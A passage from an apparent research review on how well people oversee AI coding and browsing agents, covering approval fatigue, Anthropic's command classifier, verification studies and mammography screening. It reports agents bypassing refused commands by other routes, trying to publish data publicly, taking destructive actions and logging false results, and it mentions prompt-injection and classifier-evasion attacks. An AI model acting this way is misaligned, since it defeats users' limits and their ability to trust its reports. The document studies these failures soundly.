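A more basic omission is the false alarm rate, since Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused in this study or how many the classifier would have blocked. This matters because refusing or blocking every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. In an earlier evaluation on 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so its high detection rate probably doesn't come from blocking indiscriminately.

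People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and refused only about 6% of the necessary ones.

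These prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Participants made only 18 decisions in the session, and more than a third of the actions should have been stopped, so they had good reason to keep reading. A programmer may see hundreds of terse commands, none of them dangerous. The two studies also measured different things. Anthropic's planted commands were plainly harmful, while whether a lounge pass is unwanted depends on the user. Yan's participants disagreed about some actions. Only seven of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 let it call the airport to confirm the flight.

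In a second group, a model approved eight of the necessary actions, and users reviewed only the other ten, seven of which went too far. The 44 people in this group stopped 53.9% of those seven, no more than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. Reducing the number of prompts did not help, perhaps because even 18 are too few to tire anyone.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most members used the rules to put off the decision and then said yes. When the assistant asked, the group approved two thirds of the actions that went too far, and it stopped fewer of them than either of the other groups. That comparison is less reliable because Yan recruited some of the third group's members separately.

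### Habituation to warnings

Approval fatigue closely resembles habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps recurring, which older research found in people who see security warnings. After seeing the same kind of warning many times, people stop examining it and react to what they remember. Both brain scans and eye-tracking show the effect.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured how people responded to repeated permission warnings over three weeks. Every weekday, 102 students chose three phone apps from an app store built for the experiment, then installed and rated them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record through the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data. The students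 had to pass a quiz on these rules, and they risked losing course credit if they broke them too often.

At first, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected 55%. Another group saw warnings whose colour, symbols or animation kept changing, and they still rejected 76%.

The students may also have learned that installing a risky app had no bad consequences. But this was true for both groups, and rejections fell by 32 percentage points among students whose warnings always looked the same, compared with only 11 among those whose warnings varied. Much of the decline in the first group therefore seems to come from the sameness of the warnings. Rejections fell even though the students saw only about five warnings a day, more than a third of them for risky apps. Users of a coding agent may see many times more prompts, with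 a much smaller share of dangerous ones.

Attention partly recovered after a day without warnings, but more frequent warnings reduced it. Vance and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' *Harder to Ignore?*, in which showing a message more often cut the share of people who immediately noticed a change in it to a third. In an earlier experiment by the same group, only 14% of people noticed such a change at once after seeing the message many times in quick succession. A similar share of testers stopped the planted command, though the match is probably a coincidence.

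Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. In a coding agent, a prompt to run the tests may look just like a prompt to delete a database. The designer could make the dangerous prompt stand out, but the program would first have to identify it, which is much of the classifier's job. Varying the look of every prompt at random, as in the app store, doesn't require the program to identify the dangerous ones.

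People don't always ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw in 2013. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, 33% of Firefox's warnings about faulty security certificates, and 70% of Chrome's warnings about them.

Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, but certificate warnings often appeared because an honest website was misconfigured, so ignoring one could be an informed choice. The gap between the two browsers suggests that warning design also matters. Nearly half of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, which left little time to read it. Permission prompts are more like certificate warnings, because almost all of them concern harmless commands.

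### The classifier in real work

The planted commands were clearly dangerous, but many harmful commands in real work are not. Anthropic's earlier evaluation included 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The classifier faces the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a person does. Its fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but flagged 8.5% of harmless ones, or 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, which reduces the false alarms to about 40 but lets through more of the overeager actions.

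In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) without intending it to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't affect its decision. But it can't take the user's unwritten intentions into account.

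The best argument for keeping a person involved is that users know what they intended. Anthropic's study could not test this argument because the testers had no projects of their own. Some of the 52 cases came to light only because an employee had refused the action, so attentive users do catch some of these commands. The cases can't show how often, because any that nobody noticed are missing from the collection.

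The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. No person checked the grades. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of them involve serious harm, and the systems flag all 63. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, because longer unattended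 sessions set off more alerts, the share is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally harmful.

Anthropic limits its claims for the classifier. It wrote that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its documentation, which now lists auto mode as the default on every plan, Anthropic warns that the mode does not guarantee safety. The advice is reasonable for people who do review carefully, but nearly half of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey believed that they did, and they can't tell from an approval rate whether they are right.

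In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. He worries most about prompt injection. For example, a software package's instructions might say to download some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly sends the user's data elsewhere. The command would look like ordinary setup work, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach, so that a bad command does little harm even if it is approved.

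### Reviewing the plan instead

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. The agent writes these plans in plan mode, where it studies the task and proposes an approach before it edits any files.

The two figures measure different things. The option for rejecting a plan, labelled "No, keep planning", lets the user tell the agent what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a better plan rather than responses to danger. The rate at which users detect faulty plans is also unknown, because nobody planted any. But users reject two plans in five, so they are evidently not approving them by reflex.

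People might read a plan more closely because it comes once, before the work starts, and describes the work in ordinary language. They also have to judge whether the plan is what they wanted, which they are better placed to do than anyone else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* ranks plans and displays of the exact changes to a file among the most informative things a user can be asked to approve.

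Refusing a plan also rules out more than refusing a single command, because an agent that is refused a command may look for another way to reach the same result. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route stayed within the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should let users rule out a whole approach and should show whether an action can be undone.

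But a plan is still a finished proposal, and a programmer can overlook a doubtful choice in it, as the pilots did with the computer's flight routes.

A plan also doesn't cover what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A user who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect this, and could have stopped it only if they were watching at that moment.

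## Watching an agent work and checking what it delivers

A user who has approved a plan still has to find out whether the agent carried it out properly, either by watching it work or by checking the finished result. Developers mostly check the result, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers began to study how developers do this and how much people miss.

### How developers decide what to check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Many put a lot of effort into preparation, setting limits on what the agent could do, drafting a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it run, perhaps because small jobs finish quickly. Short runs are common elsewhere too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86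 deployed agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The developers found agents' code hard to review because they had not written it. One compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. When the agent fixed a mistake, they had to read the code again, since it might have changed other parts as well. One developer still read and approved every line of serious software. Many of the others used shortcuts:

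- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took code to be correct if it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the agent's output, summaries and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

People who trust an agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where mistakes are hardest for them to notice. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the code "looked legit" to them. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed, but agreement helps only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

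Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. That view is reasonable, but interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. Like the researchers, 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its other actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who did not,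 perhaps because people who use agents heavily are more likely both to learn of such problems and to approve actions without looking closely.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people miss when an agent's code passes its tests. They had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

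In one task, the agent's function was supposed to add up gym members' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%). The share rose with self-rated programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

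The participants did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few of these failures came from doing nothing beyond the required checks:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
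| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The general checks included asking the agent to "check" its own code without telling it what to look for. Participants who did this still hadn't worked out what could be wrong, even though asking feels like verification.

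Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether sensors could reveal when someone had stopped checking properly. Participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing. The watch data did not distinguish people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Eye movements differed somewhat between the two groups, but the researchers did not find the same differences when they compared each person's successes with their own failures. Air traffic controllers who missed a conflict had looked at the radar less, but a radar display shows the conflict in a particular place. A person can look straight at a faulty line of code and see nothing wrong unless they have worked out what it should do.

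Time spent on a task was a better indicator of whether people fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect rather than finding it, so the figures don't show how much a longer look would have helped on the other tasks.

An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people check more after a visible failure and less after each success. But only six people had the task in between, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

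Feedback may have helped more. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, participants were better at recognising a defect when the evidence appeared, though they did not check more often. Since everyone received feedback, the improvement could also have come from practice.

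The 39% is not a good estimate of what happens in ordinary work. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. On the other hand, little depended on these functions, and another participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

### Summaries of what the agent did

A person checking an agent's code can at least run it, but an agent that searches the web for an answer leaves only the answer and a record of how it got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how to present that record. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser and lists its steps as it goes.

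In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it along the way. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but they didn't get the correct answer either. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, although the cart contained two.

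Participants found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A text summary linked each claim to a screenshot. A checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement of the task, then listed the agent's assumptions. Participants looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were right.

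Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took longest, at almost nine minutes a task, compared with six and a half for the other two. Each display came with different tasks, and participants made only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers per display, so the ranking could reflect easier tasks or chance.

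Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. Developers make the same inference when they treat a plan as proof that the work was done correctly. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single step. For example, an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still read the wrong price.

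For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist, the linked text and the full record in one display and compared it with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% (35 of 48 judgements) to 77% (37 of 48).

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that this small gain came from participants rejecting two fewer right answers with the new display, and that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. They found errors faster with the new one, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average confidence of 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the original display.

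The green ticks on the checklist may explain this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in detection, but it gives little reason to expect that presenting the agent's account more neatly would produce one.

The list of assumptions seems more promising, because it tells the user about choices they did not know the agent had made. Participants liked it, and a few used it to find errors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent has to look for unclear points before it carries out a plan and ask the user about any that matter. After a long or troubled run, it also has to review what it changed and the limits of its results before it reports. But an agent can list only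 the assumptions it recognises. When Magentic-UI assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, which affects the price, only two of the 12 participants noticed. The agent had asked one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

That participant was lucky, and people might catch more if they watched throughout. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on websites with "dark patterns", design tricks that push users into choices they would not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites with one trick each, such as a consent box that is already ticked. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording, approve what the agent was doing by letting it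 play, or reject it by skipping ahead.

Averaged over the 16 tricks, people avoided 72% when working alone and 85% when supervising. Much of the credit belongs to the agent. When the researchers had tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of the human supervisor:

| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
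|---|---|---|
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Each figure is based on 10 to 12 people, so only the larger differences are informative. Supervisors did better on most of these tricks but still fell for many of them, even though the agent tended to stop and ask.

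Supervisors also avoided tricks by cancelling the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. These cancellations counted as successes even if the supervisors had not noticed the trick. Since every website contained a trick, the experiment could not measure false alarms.

While watching the agent, supervisors also tended to look only at the product it had picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one of them said. Similarly, the pilots who received a finished route from the computer had not examined its individual turns. The display put the agent's written plan beside its live actions, which made supervising harder. Eight people said they switched back and forth between the two and often missed what the agent did. Thirteen said they had to guess why it had made a choice, which left them less time to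 look at the page itself.

The participants watched a recording, so they could not take over the browser as a real user could. OpenAI's agent was also an early one, from 2025. Neither limitation explains why the participants overlooked alternatives visible on the screen.

### Why a fluent record is hard to check

The pilots who received a false engine-fire message had five other indications to compare it with. These came from the engine itself, so they could contradict the message. An agent's record usually comes from the same system that made the mistake. If the agent misreads a price on a website, its log, summary and final calculation will all contain the same wrong price. The reader has to check the website to find the error.

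The amount of material makes this worse. An instrument reading is a single claim, but an agent's record may contain hundreds, with only one wrong. If a reviewer has time to verify 20 steps out of 200 and picks them at random, they have a one in ten chance of finding the wrong one. Reviewers can do better if they know which steps are risky. In the third Magentic-UI study, participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

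Some errors are omissions, which don't show up in an agent's log. In a search for tuna recipes, the agent usually didn't scroll down to a section with more recipes. Nothing in its log was false, but its list was incomplete. A user can notice this only by asking what the agent should have done, and reading a fluent account of what it did doesn't lead them to ask.

Unlike a pilot checking for a fire, someone checking an agent's work may also have to decide what counts as an error. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who noticed this disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

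All of this makes checking laborious, and people tend to check when it is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a long record often takes at least as much effort as doing the task, because the surest way to verify a web search is to repeat it.

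People may skip even a quick check, as with the false fire message. But someone reviewing an agent's work usually has more time than a pilot, and can often test the result without reading the record. Entering a charge and an equal refund, for example, takes seconds, and the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. Like an independent gauge on an engine, such a test gives the reviewer separate evidence about the code, but somebody has to think of the test first.

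*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents should produce evidence suited to the task. For a data-processing program, this could be a short note on how it treats missing values. For a web page, it could be the page itself, so the user can judge the design at a glance. The page is better evidence because the note is another account by the agent of its own work.

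### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these difficulties grow with use, because users get into the habit of approving quickly and lose skills they would have kept by doing the work themselves.

Most of this is Bainbridge's 1983 argument applied to agents, but the effect of training is new. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions, including whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads well, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users will then approve these even faster, and the next round of training will favour them more strongly. This could happen without any developer intending it.

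This position paper reports no experiment, and some steps of its argument are better supported than others. There is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they lose skills, because the studies of pilots and endoscopists had no good way to separate lost skill from other causes. In the experiment with silent defects, people who had used agents a lot were no worse at catching errors than people who had not. That experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the argument. The loop through training is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that users prefer models that flatter them, which makes the loop plausible, but they don't document an agent that became harder to oversee in this way. Developers can also train on results that don't depend on a user's approval, such as whether a program works.

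One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long task. People may still be able to learn, like the participants who found out halfway through how their code had performed. But users at work seldom find out so quickly what they missed.

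Mitchell and colleagues think better displays are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, and the Magentic-UI results support them. They reply to the suggestion that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has demonstrated this, and that users want different and sometimes conflicting things. In the aquarium task, for example, no agent could know which day's price a family had in mind without asking.

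### Which remedies researchers have tested

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies and recommend using several together. Some slow the user down at important moments. The program could ask users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or to state the assumption behind their approval. Others reduce the number of decisions, for example by letting the agent finish a unit of work and presenting all the changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't gain from approving the agent's work.

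Researchers have tested the idea of committing to a view first more directly than most of the other ideas. Psychologists call this kind of device a cognitive forcing function. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried such functions on 199 people in 2021 and, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), they reduced overreliance where explanations had failed. But *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the bias of 373 people who had an AI's recommendation when they judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The failure was clearest among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

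These experiments involved single decisions. A reviewer can write down a diagnosis before seeing the computer's, but can't easily write down what 200 steps of an agent's work should look like. They could still state in advance what a correct result must do, such as return zero for a charge and an equal refund. This would probably address the most common failure in the silent-defect experiment, where people checked without testing any particular requirement, though Dissanayake and colleagues did not test any remedy.

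If users have to explain every approval, they may learn to type anything that makes the question go away. A "Verify" label on every instruction similarly did little for Skitka's students. Mitchell and colleagues reserve such questions for high-stakes moments, so someone has to identify those moments. They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives companies that sell agents a reason to leave the questions out.

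Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. This is a well-established way to measure oversight, and Anthropic used it on its 1,053 testers. It is less clear whether it also improves oversight, since the operators in the Berlin simulation learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had experienced. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use monitoring data to judge employees' performance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people know it is a target.

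They also suggest tracking whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as the reviewer tires. They present no test of either proposal, and both are new. The case for breaks and rotation comes mainly from research on fatigue and attention, not from trials with people who supervise agents.

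## When a human check adds safety

Reviewing takes time, and so do breaks, planted errors and questions before approval. Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the machine errs, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how much harm those errors would have done. A short formula combines these three factors.

### What a check is worth

Suppose a person looks at each action before a machine takes it and can block it. The average value of this check depends on six quantities:

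- *p*, the base rate of harmful actions
- *d*, the reviewer's detection rate for those actions
- *L*, the harm avoided each time the reviewer stops one
- *f*, the reviewer's false alarm rate on harmless actions
- *w*, the cost of blocking a harmless action
- *c*, the cost of looking at one action, whatever the verdict.

An action is harmful with probability *p*, and the reviewer then stops it with probability *d*, so the average benefit is *p·d·L*. Harmless actions make up the remaining share, 1 − *p*, and wrongly blocking some of them costs (1 − *p*)·*f·w* on average. The reviewer spends *c* on every action. The value of the check per action is therefore

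*p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·w* − *c*.

This is above zero, and the check is worth having, when

*p* > (*f·w* + *c*) / (*d·L* + *f·w*).

The harm and the burden of the check have to be measured in the same unit. Hours of work will do for most software, but there is no obvious unit when the harm is a death or a wrongful arrest.

As the machine improves, *p* falls and the benefit of checking falls in proportion, but reviewing each action takes just as long. A human check that was worth the time when a system was new can therefore stop being worth it within a few years, even if the reviewer is just as careful.

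An automated check that runs first has a similar effect. If it catches a share *a* of the harmful actions, only *p*·(1 − *a*) remain for the person to find. The person's detection rate becomes *d′*, the share they catch of the harmful actions that the automated check missed. The benefit is then *p*·(1 − *a*)·*d′*·*L*. The drawbacks of the human check hardly change, since the person still looks at almost every action.

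### Ten harmful commands in 10,000

Suppose a coding agent issues 10,000 commands, of which ten are harmful, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. That takes 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. In Anthropic's study, testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, the company's classifier blocked 89%, and testers stopped 5.2% of those the classifier missed. At these rates, the results are:

| Arrangement | Harmful commands stopped | Hours of reviewing | Hours per command stopped |
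|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 1.4 | 56 | 41 |
| Classifier alone | 8.9 | 0 | – |
| Person added behind the classifier | 0.06 more | 56 | about 975 |

For every 10,000 commands, the classifier misses 1.1 harmful ones. A person checking after it would stop 5.2% of those, or about 0.06, and so would have to review about 175,000 commands to stop one harmful one.

The study did not report how often testers refused harmless commands. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so they can't be wrongly refusing much more than 3% of harmless commands. If all those refusals were mistakes and each took a minute, they would add five hours to the 56. A person checking without the classifier would then be worthwhile if the average harmful command did more than about 45 hours' worth of damage. For a person checking behind the classifier, the threshold rises to more than 1,000 hours.

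Some commands could do enough damage to justify a human check. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have cut off hundreds of processors during training runs. The company's advice to review high-stakes changes personally is therefore consistent with its finding that people add almost nothing on average.

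That advice also suggests reviewing fewer commands more carefully. Suppose the reviewer checks only the 100 commands that affect live systems, and that these include half of the harmful commands the classifier missed. Spending five minutes on each takes a little over eight hours. If the extra time raises detection to 50%, the reviewer stops about 0.28 harmful commands, nearly five times as many as before in about a seventh of the time. The 50% is a guess, and the plan works only if somebody can identify which 100 commands to review.

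### How far the example can be trusted

All three detection rates come from one study, in which the testers had no projects of their own at risk. The rate for commands the classifier missed is especially uncertain because it is based on six commands out of 116. The true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so the person would stop only 0.02 to 0.12 more commands.

The formula also treats *d* as fixed, although it depends on the job. The testers' detection rate fell to about 5% after 50 prompts, and a reviewer at that rate would stop an average of only 0.5 harmful commands in the example. Each tester was also shown a planted command within a single session, whereas only one in 1,000 commands in the example is harmful. People searching baggage images missed a larger share of targets when the targets were rare, so the example probably overstates the reviewer's detection rate. A good classifier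 makes the problem worse because the reviewer behind it sees harmful commands even less often.

The classifier's miss rate also depends on the kind of command. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases in which an agent had been overeager. The company later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, to look for attacks that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

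The real overeager cases are the most favourable to human review, because a second check is worth most when the person has information the first check lacked. The classifier usually missed these cases because it misjudged what the user had agreed to, which the user knows. If all ten harmful commands were of this kind, the classifier would miss 1.7 of them. A user who recognised half of those would stop about 0.85, or 15 times as many as in the table. Nobody has measured how many of these commands users would recognise, but the comparison shows why *d′* matters so much.

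Finally, the formula assumes that blocking an action prevents the harm. If the agent then finds another route to the same result, the block only delays the harm. The formula also leaves out reasons for human involvement that have little to do with catching errors, such as giving people someone to appeal to.

### One reader or two in breast screening

Researchers have tested how to allocate reviewers' time in breast-cancer screening, where missed cancers can kill and specialists are scarce. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, or breast X-ray. The MASAI trial in southwest Sweden used an AI system to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

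*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that, between April 2021 and December 2022, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

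For scores of 8 and above, the system could also mark suspicious areas on the image. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologists turned them on, which they were supposed to do only at the end of their reading. But they could see the overall risk score from the start, and they had instructions to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

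The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and the radiologists found more cancers:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

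Radiologists found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings in the AI group and 2.4 in the other. They called back almost the same number of women who turned out to be healthy, 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other, so extra false alarms don't explain the higher detection rate.

Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily an improvement, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported a final result of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, which allowed a rate up to 20%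 higher, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, but this rise overstates how many cancers AI kept from surfacing between screenings. The counts were 262 of 355 without AI and 338 of 420 with it, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may still have helped, since many were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers.

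The trial is good evidence that a hospital can halve radiologists' reading without losing safety. It is weaker evidence about what the radiologists contributed, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. The trial also changed several things at once, so the risk scores, the hidden marks, the second reading of high-risk images and the rule for the top 1% could each account for some of the extra cancers found.

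The radiologists had advantages that few people who approve an agent's commands have. Most of them read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and looking for cancers was their only task while reading. When an image had a high risk score, they also knew it was more likely than most to show cancer, which may have made them search harder.

### Radiologists with wrong ratings

Expertise did not protect radiologists in an experiment where the AI suggested the answer itself. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that describe how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which were for training, but the researchers made it wrong on 12 of the remaining 40.

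The radiologists chose the right category much less often when the suggestion was wrong:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. As in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, no group worked without suggestions, so wrong advice may not explain all of each gap. Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart, and choosing a slightly wrong one is less serious than missing a cancer.

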